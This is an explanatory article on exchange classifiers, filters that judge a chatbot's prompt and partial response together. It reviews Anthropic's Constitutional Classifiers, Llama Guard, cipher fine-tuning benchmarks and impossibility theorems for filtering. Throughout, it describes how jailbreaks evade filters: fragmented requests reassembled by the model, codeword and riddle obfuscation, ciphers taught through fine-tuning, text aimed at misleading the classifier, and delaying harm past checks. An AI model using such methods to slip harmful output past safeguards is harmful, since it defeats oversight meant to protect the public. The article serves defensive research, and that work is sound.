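# Exchange classifiers: judging a model's output together with its input, and why this resists obfuscation

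## What an exchange classifier is and how it differs from input and output filters

An exchange classifier is a safety filter for a large language model, and is usually a smaller language model that runs alongside the main one. It repeatedly reads the user's prompt together with the response while the main model is still writing, and it can cut the response off partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used an exchange classifier to replace an earlier pair of filters that read the prompt and the response separately. Attackers had learned to get past the pair by making the model disguise its answers, or by scattering pieces of a harmful request through an innocent-looking prompt.

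### Jailbreaks, and why developers add filters

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give content its safeguards should block. Role-play, ciphers and prompts stuffed with examples have all worked in the past. Anthropic's filters aim mainly at universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a single strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. The domain in this case is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

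They single out universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make such a weapon needs correct help at many steps and cannot check the answers. A trick that works on one question leaves most of the job undone. Sharma and colleagues offer a toy model, meant only as an illustration, of a process with 50 steps that must all succeed. The novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with full answers and a 50% chance with half the detail. If safeguards leave the attacker with full answers at 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones at the rest, the chance of finishing the whole process drops by about five orders of magnitude. The model treats the steps as independent, although a real novice could go back and ask again.

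Training the main model to refuse harmful requests has not reliably stopped jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried an easier version of the problem, in which a model only has to refuse to help build a bomb. Both ordinary safety training and extra training on known jailbreaks failed against at least one attack on every model they tested. Sharma and colleagues also tried to train away successful attacks, but found that the training often did not generalize, for instance from plain text to code. Developers can retrain a separate classifier after a new attack without changing the main model, and an attacker has to defeat both systems at once. A classifier is not sufficient by itself, since Wang and colleagues also broke every classifier they tested, including their own.

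### What each filter conditions on

Let $x$ be the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three kinds of filter differ in the evidence they use to estimate harm.

| Filter | Reads | Estimates | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | the prompt | $P(\text{harm} \mid x)$ | before the model answers |
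| Output-only classifier | the response so far | $P(\text{harm} \mid y_{\le t})$ | while the model answers |
| Exchange classifier | both | $P(\text{harm} \mid x, y_{\le t})$ | before and while the model answers |

At $t = 0$ there is no response yet, so the exchange classifier's estimate is the same as the input classifier's. The two estimates diverge once the model starts to write.

An input classifier judges a prompt without any evidence of how the model will respond. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. Only the second exchange is harmful, but an input classifier must assign both the same $P(\text{harm} \mid x)$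 because the prompt is the same. To measure how common this is, they gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the models, and just 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Part of that gap arises because two of the four prompt collections use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not involve a request for anything dangerous.

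Output-only classifiers have the opposite problem, because a reply's meaning often depends on the question. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. An input classifier would rightly let the innocent question through and miss the crime recommended in the reply. A filter that reads only the reply has a fair chance of catching the theft, though it could not tell what "one" refers to. This limitation becomes serious when an attacker puts the incriminating context in the prompt, for example by agreeing with the model that "food flavorings" will stand for chemical reagents.

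### Setting the threshold

Each filter produces a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a catch rate means little unless we also know how many ordinary conversations the filter blocks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore fix the refusal rate first. They run the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and set the threshold so that the classifier blocks 0.1% of them, nearly all of which are false alarms. They then keep that threshold and measure how well the classifier stops attacks.

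For a filter that scores a response many times over, a conversation counts as blocked if any one of the scores crosses the line. With $s_t$ for the score at point $t$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the procedure amounts to

$$\text{choose } \tau \text{ so that } \Pr_{\text{WildChat}}\big[\max_t s_t > \tau\big] = 0.001, \quad \text{then measure } \Pr_{\text{attacks}}\big[\max_t s_t > \tau\big].$$

A filter that checks continuously flags text when its maximum score crosses the threshold. Each additional score is another chance for a false alarm, so the threshold needs to be at least as high as that of a filter that checks the same text once.

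Other groups have set thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues had two filters, so they tried combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false alarms stayed under preset limits, including an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Wang and colleagues worked in the reverse direction. They lowered the threshold until the classifier stopped every successful jailbreak they had, then measured what share of harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark it would refuse at that setting, and counted the classifier as broken if the share exceeded 5%. This test is stricter, since one missed attack with a very low harm score can make the classifier fail. Fixing the refusal rate is more useful for comparing designs that have to serve paying customers, and it allows a direct comparison between the two-filter system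 and the exchange classifier, but it depends on WildChat resembling the traffic a filter will receive in use.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

The two-filter system that the exchange classifier replaced dates from early 2025. It is named after a constitution, which here means a written list of rules about content. One part of the list sets out what to block, which in the version for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The other part sets out what to allow, such as the chemistry of baking, soap-making or water treatment. This part also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing scams, so that the classifiers learn to leave those to other safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues included training examples based on the permitted topics, robustness rose by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers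 could place the boundary between blocked and allowed content more exactly.

A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in all these categories. Sharma and colleagues filter out accidental refusals and create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. Because the data is synthetic, developers can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and retraining, without collecting examples by hand.

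Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier is a language model that receives the conversation inside a fixed template of instructions. The template ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, and the classifier completes it. They also trained this classifier to block any prompt that tries to set up a code with the model or otherwise make the response unintelligible to someone who hasn't seen the prompt. So they had noticed that a filter that sees only the output can miss such responses, and they relied on the input classifier to block the prompts that ask for them.

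The output-only classifier works on a stream. Chatbots show text as they produce it, and a filter that waited for the full answer would either hold everything up or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at each token into a score $\sigma(z_t)$ between 0 and 1. The training target at every token is the label $h$ of the whole response, harmful or harmless, so the classifier learns to predict from an opening passage how the complete text will turn out. The loss adds up the errors over all the prefixes:

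$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(h, p_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong yes-or-no prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which acts as a regulariser. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually change $p_t$ from the plain score to the highest score so far, $\max_{i \le t} \sigma(z_i)$. The highest score better matches actual use, because the system cannot reverse a decision to stop. It is also harder to optimise, since only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, so they phase it in.

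The added layer made streaming simple, but in their comparisons, classifiers with it did worse than classifiers that write out a verdict, on both prompts and responses. A streaming filter can also recognise harm but stop the response too late. Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked response at the token where the filter would have fired, and found that the text a user would already have read was harmful in 117 of about 10,000 cases (1.17%).

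The main results are for classifiers that were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The 86% is for a model with normal safety training and no classifiers. The attacks were automated attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, using techniques that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The refusal figure is based on 5,000 sampled conversations from Claude.ai, so the increase is about 19 refusals. The computation figure is an estimate from average message lengths and list prices.

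Sharma and colleagues opened a stricter prototype to human attackers, and these numbers do not describe it. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

### How the exchange classifier runs

The 2026 design uses one classifier in place of both filters. When a prompt arrives, the exchange classifier scores it alone, as an input classifier would. If the score is above the threshold, the main model doesn't start a response. Otherwise the main model begins responding, and the classifier receives the new tokens in batches. After each batch, it scores the prompt together with the whole response so far. Generation stops as soon as one of these scores crosses the threshold.

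Suppose the Wi-Fi question above goes to a model behind such a filter, and the filter was trained on a constitution that covers computer intrusion. The prompt might look suspicious but score below the threshold. If the model starts to refuse, the score should drop, and the user gets the full reply. If the model starts listing steps, the score should rise, and the filter stops the reply after a sentence or two. An input classifier would have to treat everyone who sends that prompt the same way, because it doesn't see the reply.

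Reprocessing a long conversation from the beginning after every batch would take a great deal of compute. With prompt caching, the classifier stores its intermediate results for the text it has already processed and computes only the new part. The design still uses about 50% more compute than the two-filter system, because a larger model now reads the responses.

The system also has to stop sending text once a classifier fires. During tests of the 2025 prototype, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output-only classifier had fired.

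Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and fed it responses as well as prompts, instead of training a model specially for the role. They report that it was effective. The wording of the 2025 template suggests why this could work. It covers both user and assistant turns and explicitly includes partial or truncated responses, so a half-finished exchange is close to what the classifier was built to judge. Cunningham and colleagues also note that an exchange classifier could run alongside an output-only classifier as an additional layer, though they tested it alone.

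*SentGuard* (2026) describes a range of options for how often to score. Running the filter at every token gives the shortest delay but requires a call per token and often means judging an incomplete phrase. Running it once, on the complete response, gives full context but no chance to intervene. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence. *PGuard* (2026) scores the prompt before generation begins and can then score the response once every fixed number of tokens, on the reasoning that harm usually shows up across a phrase or passage. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores at every token with little compute. A small linear layer reads the classifier's internal state at each position, and since that state depends only on the prompt and the response up to that point, a single pass over the text gives a verdict for every prefix.

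However its checks are scheduled, a streaming filter has to judge a response before the rest of it exists. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as the reason streaming filters often cut off sensitive but harmless answers and lose accuracy against jailbreaks. Adding the prompt gives the classifier more evidence at each check, but a response that turns harmful later will still look harmless at the start.

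### Earlier filters that read both sides

Judging a response together with its prompt predates the exchange classifier. Inan and colleagues, at Meta, released Llama Guard in December 2023. They labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on three-quarters of them, keeping the rest for evaluation. The model has two tasks, assessing the user's messages and assessing the assistant's, which differ only in the wording of the instructions. For the second task, the model receives the conversation, including the user's message, and the probability it assigns to the word "safe" or "unsafe" serves as the score. In the notation used above, this is $P(\text{harm} \mid x, y_{\le T})$, where $T$ is the length of the finished response. Llama Guard therefore conditions on the same information as an exchange classifier, but Inan and colleagues do not describe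 using it during generation. They also warned that text inside the conversation might manipulate the filter.

A year later, Wang and colleagues called a filter that receives only the response an output classifier and one that receives both prompt and response a transcript classifier. They put Llama Guard 2, the successor to Meta's model, in the second group. They tested filters against attacks that an automated program kept rewriting until they got past the filter. To stop every successful attack, two versions of Llama Guard 2 would have had to refuse around 6% of harmless instructions, while three output classifiers from another project would have had to refuse at most 0.35%. The filters also differed in underlying model and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt, but it shows that a filter with access to both sides can still be the weaker one. Wang and colleagues'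 own transcript classifier, a prompted GPT-4o that reasons through a checklist, stopped all but one of 321 known jailbreaks, and the one it missed worked consistently.

Streaming filters with access to the prompt also existed before January 2026. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that receives the user's prompt at the same time as the main model, labels it, and then labels each token of the response as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a filter on a live stream, kept its refusal rate low enough for a commercial product, and paid people to try to break it. That work is their contribution, since the idea of reading both the prompt and the response was not new.

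## Why seeing the prompt makes a disguised answer harder to hide

### The attacks that got past two separate filters

When Anthropic continued testing its two-filter system, attackers found two main ways around it. One is the reconstruction attack, in which the user breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, hides them in a larger text and has the model reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with code in which several short functions each return a fragment of a question. The prompt looks like a programming task to an input classifier.

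In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Attackers had models replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, such as "food flavorings" for reagents, or reply in metaphors and riddles. In the published example, which concerns an ordinary acid, the prompt sets a riddle whose clues point to the ingredients, and the model replies in the riddle's vocabulary, with advice on capturing "winter's breath". The reply still outlines a laboratory procedure, including a glass vessel and a vapour that condenses, but a filter that receives only the reply has little evidence of what the procedure makes.

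Attackers can combine a scattered request with a disguised answer. Scattering the request may get it past the input classifier, but the output-only classifier would still flag a plain answer. Anthropic attributes part of the old system's weakness to this combination, because the filters judged the prompt and the response separately while the attacks linked them.

### Where the key to a code comes from

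To disguise an answer with substitute words, a model needs a rule that connects them to the real ones. Users often supply this rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to call reagents "flavorings". An exchange classifier can read that instruction, while an output-only classifier has to guess that "flavorings" are reagents.

Other codes need no explanation, because the model learned them in its original training. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, which a reader can decode without the prompt. A classifier built on a language model has probably met base64 in training too, and the prompt adds little whether or not it manages to decode the response. The same is true of putting extra characters between the letters of a word, as in the code illustration. Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks to measure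 how much obfuscation harms a model's answers, and neither used a disguise that depended on the prompt. The advantage of an exchange classifier should therefore be largest for codes that the user invents in the conversation, which are only some of the codes that attackers use.

### A worked example

A made-up example illustrates how much the key can matter. Suppose one chat in 100,000 uses a code to hide weapons information, and odd sentences, such as a warning not to inhale a food flavoring, are 100 times more likely in coded chats than in others. If a response contains such a sentence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the chat is coded by 100, from 1:100,000 to 1:1,000, which is a probability of about 0.1%. A filter that blocked on this evidence would stop about a thousand innocent chats for every coded one.

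Now suppose the filter also reads the prompt, in which the user tells the model to call certain chemicals by the names of flavorings. Say that such an instruction is 50,000 times likelier in coded chats. With $a$ for the instruction in the prompt and $b$ for the odd sentence in the response, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{coded}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{not coded}\mid a,b)} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 50{,}000\times 100 = 50.$$

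Odds of 50 to 1 are a probability of about 98%.

| Evidence | Odds that the chat is coded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| odd sentence in the response | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| substitution in the prompt | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| both | 50 to 1 | 98% |

The table also shows why two separate filters are weaker than one filter that reads both the input and the output. If each blocks at a probability of 50%, this chat passes both, because the input classifier gives it 33% and the output-only classifier gives it 0.1%. The two filters cover all the evidence between them, but neither can combine it into one judgment.

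Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the prompt and the response are independent evidence once we know whether the chat is coded. Real chats will often break this assumption. For example, a novelist who asks the model to rename chemicals as flavorings will also get odd sentences. In the extreme case, the odd sentence is equally common after innocent and harmful renamings, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 33%. If it is ten times more likely after a harmful renaming, the probability is 83%. Even 33% is more than 300 times the probability based on the response alone.

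### Why scattered requests show up once the model answers

In a reconstruction attack, the response provides the useful extra evidence. Before the model answers, the harmful question exists only as fragments in a long, mostly harmless text. An input classifier would have to put the fragments together itself, and there are few signs to distinguish the prompts that need this from the many others that contain code.

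The main model reassembles the fragments when it begins to answer. It may write out the assembled question or go straight to the reply, and the classifier can judge either one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the attacks often became detectable at this point, because models tended to reassemble the fragments in ways that resembled ciphers, which the researchers had already trained their input classifiers to block.

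An output-only classifier reads the same first words and would probably catch a harmful question in plain English, so the attacker asks for strange formatting. On its own, the formatted text might be a puzzle or a typing exercise. An exchange classifier also reads the instruction to collect fragments from the code and reply in that format, which makes the innocent explanations less likely. The model has written some text by then, but this does little harm if the text only restates the question.

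### What an optimal classifier gains

More information never hurts a decision-maker who uses it perfectly, because ignoring it is always an option. Consider every possible rule for blocking that takes both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Rules that use only the response belong to this set, since they are the rules that give the same verdict whatever the prompt. So for any permitted rate of false alarms $\alpha$,

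$$\max_{f(x,y):\ \text{FA}(f)\le\alpha} P(f\text{ blocks}\mid\text{harm})\ \ge \max_{g(y):\ \text{FA}(g)\le\alpha} P(g\text{ blocks}\mid\text{harm}),$$

where FA is the share of harmless exchanges that a rule blocks. The prompt gains nothing if $P(\text{harm}\mid x,y)=P(\text{harm}\mid y)$, meaning that the response already contains everything relevant. A base64 answer that the classifier can decode comes close to this case.

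The same argument covers the two-filter system, because its rule, which blocks if either score crosses its threshold, is one of the many rules that take both texts. The argument also holds if attackers adapt. A defender with access to both texts could always use the best output-only rule, so the worst attack against the best exchange rule succeeds no more often than the worst attack against the best output-only rule.

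All of this compares the best possible rules, and training does not guarantee that a classifier will find them.

### Receiving the key without being able to use it

Mishra and colleagues gave safety classifiers the response as well as the prompt, but this helped only the classifiers built to read responses. A classifier might likewise receive the key to a code and not use it.

Size is one likely reason an exchange classifier can still miss a disguised answer. The one that Cunningham and colleagues tested is smaller than Claude Opus 4, the model it guarded. A code that the larger model can follow may be too hard for the smaller one, even when it can see the instructions. Attackers can exploit this only to a point, because obfuscation also tends to make the main model's answers worse.

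A classifier can sometimes work without decoding the answer, because it can learn to treat an attempt to set up a code as grounds for blocking. Anthropic trained its 2025 input classifier to do this. People who enjoy ciphers or write spy fiction then get more refusals, which count toward the developer's small limit on false alarms.

### The attacker writes the prompt

An attacker who knows that a classifier reads the prompt can choose a prompt with an innocent explanation. In the example above, most of the evidence came from an instruction that was 50,000 times more likely in coded chats. Suppose the attacker presents the same substitution as part of a fantasy game that many innocent users also play, so that the instruction is only 50 times more likely in coded chats. The odds are then 1 to 20, or about 5%. This is still far above 0.1%, but too low for a filter that must avoid blocking ordinary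 users.

The prompt can also contain text aimed at the classifier, such as false instructions about how to judge the conversation, or strings that an automated search has found to lower its score. Inan and colleagues gave a similar warning when they released Llama Guard. An output-only classifier is less exposed, because the attacker first has to get the main model to write the misleading text.

The earlier input classifier had this weakness too, but a prompt that fooled it did not directly affect the output-only classifier behind it. With a single exchange classifier, the same misleading text can affect its judgment of both the prompt and the response. This is a reason to keep an output-only classifier as a second layer.

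### Codes learned in fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by training a private copy of it on their own examples. An attacker can teach the model a cipher with harmless examples, and then train it on harmful questions and answers written in the cipher. After that, the attacker can write to the model in cipher without explaining the cipher in the prompt. The key is in the model's weights, so even a classifier that reads the whole exchange does not see the key.

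Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a benchmark for this problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with seven ciphers. Five of these replace letters with other letters or with numbers, and the result looks like gibberish. The other two hide the message in lines of verse, one word to a line. Youstra and colleagues then compared four monitors, with these detection rates for harmful content:

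| Monitor | Letter and number ciphers | Verse, hidden word last | Verse, hidden word first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model with instructions to watch for ciphers | 100% | 80.7% | 45.8% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to check the text itself | 99.7–99.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Linear probe | 96.8–100% | 99.3% | 100% |

The separate Claude model caught every message in the letter and number ciphers without having the keys. It had instructions to reject encrypted text, and gibberish is easy to recognise as encrypted even without decoding it. Verse doesn't look encrypted, and the model missed more than half the messages in one of the two verse ciphers. So a classifier that reads text can stop an obvious code without the key, but it has to refuse harmless messages in that code too.

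The fine-tuned model does have the key, but the attacker trained it and could train it to be a bad monitor. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, avoids part of this problem. The model has to decode a message's meaning before it can answer, and the probe detects traces of that meaning. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers, but adding examples from a single family of ciphers improved it sharply.

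Youstra and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of ciphers and did not try attacks designed to fool it. They dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the model could not produce harmful answers in them, but they expect future models to learn harder ones. They also point to an attack by Davies and colleagues in which the fine-tuned model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing between two ordinary refusals. The text of these refusals is harmless, and Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against this attack.

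### Requests spread over several conversations

Unless the product carries memories between chats, a key from an earlier chat usually doesn't help an attacker, because the model no longer has it either. But an attacker can split a task between chats without any such memory, which *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a mosaic prompt. The paper's example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A user could request the program's functions in separate conversations, where each has a harmless use, and combine them afterwards.

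In a reconstruction attack, the model joins the pieces inside one exchange, where the classifier can read the result, but in a mosaic attack the user joins them elsewhere, so no single exchange contains anything to block. The user must already know how the pieces fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. An expert is more likely to know this than the novices Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop. To detect a mosaic attack, a developer would have to look at a user's conversations together.

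### What the impossibility results assume

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that filtering outputs by their meaning is impossible under certain conditions. They start from the principle that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. They assume that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse.

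Suppose the filter permits some output $a$ and forbids some output $b$. There is a reversible transformation $g$ with $g(b)=a$. The model may have applied $g$, and the user may know how to undo it, so $a$ might be $b$ in disguise and the filter has to forbid $a$ too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted output, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

An exchange classifier has more information than the theorem assumes a filter has. The model needs instructions for $g$, and if they are in the prompt, the classifier can read them. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result would not apply to "global" methods, which use both inputs and outputs. The theorem also assumes that the filter must be certain, so it has to block any text that could possibly be a code. A filter that works with probabilities can let a cake recipe through because cake recipes are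 almost never codes.

Their other result still applies to global methods. It uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property (leaving aside properties that all programs have or none do). A prompt may contain a program that decodes a hidden request, and no filter can predict what every such program will do. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the practical problem is hard too. An exchange classifier's task is somewhat easier because the main model has already carried out at least part of the program by the time the classifier reads the response. If the program also encodes the answer, the classifier still has to work out how.

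Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that some models have no efficient prompt filter. Their main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. A standard version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square $r$ about $t$ times in sequence, and running many computers in parallel does not help much.

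The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle decrypts it. A language model that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose its words, and the attacker replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Because the replacement looks random, the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

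Anthropic's exchange classifier is also smaller than the model it guards, so this part of the set-up is realistic. But the theorem concerns a filter that judges the prompt before the model answers. An exchange classifier also reads the answer, which in the proof is almost the same as if the user had asked the harmful question openly. The attacker could avoid giving the classifier a readable answer by having the hidden request specify a code for the reply. The key would then be in a part of the prompt the classifier cannot decrypt, so reading the prompt would give it little advantage over an output-only classifier.

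The target model in this proof is deliberately artificial, as Ball and colleagues accept. They show that such a model can exist, not that an ordinary chatbot would behave this way when asked. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole more than $60 million. Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, but require the model to hold a secret key that works with the attacker's prompts. The fine-tuning attacks are probably the closest practical case, because the attacker puts a key into the model.

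Ball and colleagues' impossibility result for output filters also applies to exchange classifiers, because it already gives the filter both the prompt and the answer. It holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. However, they prove it only for cases where judging the harm is itself very hard, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Where harmful answers are easy to recognise, they say output filters are "trivial to construct". The proof hides the harm behind a puzzle that takes so long to solve that a human user could not extract it either, although an easier puzzle would still defeat weaker filters. The result therefore fits a malicious model whose advice has bad consequences that nobody foresees better than it fits weapons instructions, which a novice has to be able to understand and follow.

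Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported the cryptographic work as showing that such systems can never be completely safe. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, but the theorems don't establish how many attacks a filter will miss in practice. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, estimated how often harmful outputs got through filters with different amounts of computation, testing a range of current models on prompts from cybersecurity scenarios and a public safety dataset. The rate fell as the filters used more computation, but it levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. Glukhov and colleagues had already recommended that developers plan for some failures by controlling who has access to a model and monitoring how people use it, as they do elsewhere in computer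 security.

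## Tests of classifiers shown the prompt, the response or both

In theory, the best possible classifiers benefit from reading both the prompt and the response, but trained classifiers may not. Researchers can test trained classifiers by collecting exchanges, labelling the harmful ones, and showing a classifier the prompt, the response or both.

### How often a bad prompt leads to a bad response

Mishra and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and obtained 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It marked 1,535 pairs (3.66%) as harmful.

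Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with one on 95% of pairs and the other on 93%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. However, one person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other 103 and the judge 163, so the results depend somewhat on whose standard the judge's labels match.

The label on a prompt says very little about the label on the response. The two agree on 50.46% of pairs, but even unrelated labels would agree on almost as many. With 53% of prompts labelled malicious and 3.66% of responses labelled harmful, chance agreement is

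$$0.53 \times 0.0366 + 0.47 \times 0.9634 \approx 0.47.$$

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is $(0.505 - 0.472)/(1 - 0.472) \approx 0.06$. Agreement is low partly because "malicious" has mixed meanings in the prompt collections. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from models giving safe answers to bad requests.

An input classifier that blocked exactly the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models would stop about 3,560 responses across all seven, of which only 1,535, or 43%, were harmful. A developer who guards a single model could do better by blocking only the prompts that draw harmful responses from that model, but would probably have to identify those prompts again for each new version.

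### What the response adds

Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful responses are this rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time. Mishra and colleagues rely mainly on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision $P$ against recall $r$ for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it,

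$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr,$$

is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful exchanges, which is 0.036 in the test set.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested each one with and without the response. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are language models built to judge both prompts and responses. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are smaller detectors of malicious prompts, and LAYA is a text encoder with a small decision layer.

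| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |

Every classifier does better when it sees the response, by 0.19 to 0.31 for four of them and by much more for Llama Guard. The test set has 6,998 exchanges, about 249 of them harmful. At the thresholds Mishra and colleagues chose, Llama Guard catches about 218 of the harmful ones with about 73 false alarms when it sees the response, and about 212 with roughly 2,800 false alarms when it doesn't.

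Llama Guard's jump from 0.052 on the prompt alone to 0.885 with both texts exaggerates the value of the response. The other classifiers score 0.38 to 0.51 on the prompt alone, so prompts contain useful evidence. Llama Guard had probably learned to rely on the response and therefore scored poorly when Mishra and colleagues withheld it. They did not train any classifier on prompts alone, and they acknowledge that one might do better. A more cautious comparison is between the best prompt-only score, 0.510, and the best score with both texts, 0.885.

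Even the best result falls short of what a commercial filter needs. Llama Guard's 73 false alarms are about 1.1% of the harmless exchanges, while Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifier to block 0.1% of conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because more than half the prompts in this test are labelled malicious and ordinary traffic is much easier to classify.

### How early the evidence appears

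An exchange classifier has to decide before the response is complete. To measure how much this reduces performance, Mishra and colleagues gave the fine-tuned classifiers only the first 10% of each response, then 20%, and so on. With 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no response to 0.78 with 30%. The other four classifiers made most of their gain in the first 10%.

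These classifiers were trained only on complete responses, and classifiers trained to decide early might do better still. Mishra and colleagues cite a monitor by Li and colleagues that learned from labels on individual tokens. It needed about 18% of a response on average to reach a macro-F1 score of 0.95. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, and gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight.

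Most of the early evidence is probably the model agreeing or refusing, which it often does in its first few words. This evidence helps much less when the attacker has asked for a riddle. Mishra and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the monitor could have the model open with harmless text or delay the harmful part until after a check.

The tests scored each prefix separately and did not include a filter that stops a response at the first alarm. Such a filter could raise a false alarm at any check, so its precision could be lower than the precision measured on single prefixes.

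### Using the prompt to decide which responses to check

A developer could save computing power by checking responses only when the prompt looks harmful. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides data on how well this would work. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity from safe to high. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filtering turned off, and the annotators rated prompts and responses separately on the same scale.

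61% of responses were less severe than their prompts, 36% were at the same level, and 3.2% were worse. Checking responses only when the prompt was rated above "safe" would have meant reviewing about 850 responses to find 109 of the 141 harmful ones, a precision of 0.128 and a recall of 0.773. This rule uses human ratings of the prompts, so a better input classifier would not fix the problem. In this collection, about 13% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the safe ones led to a harmful response.

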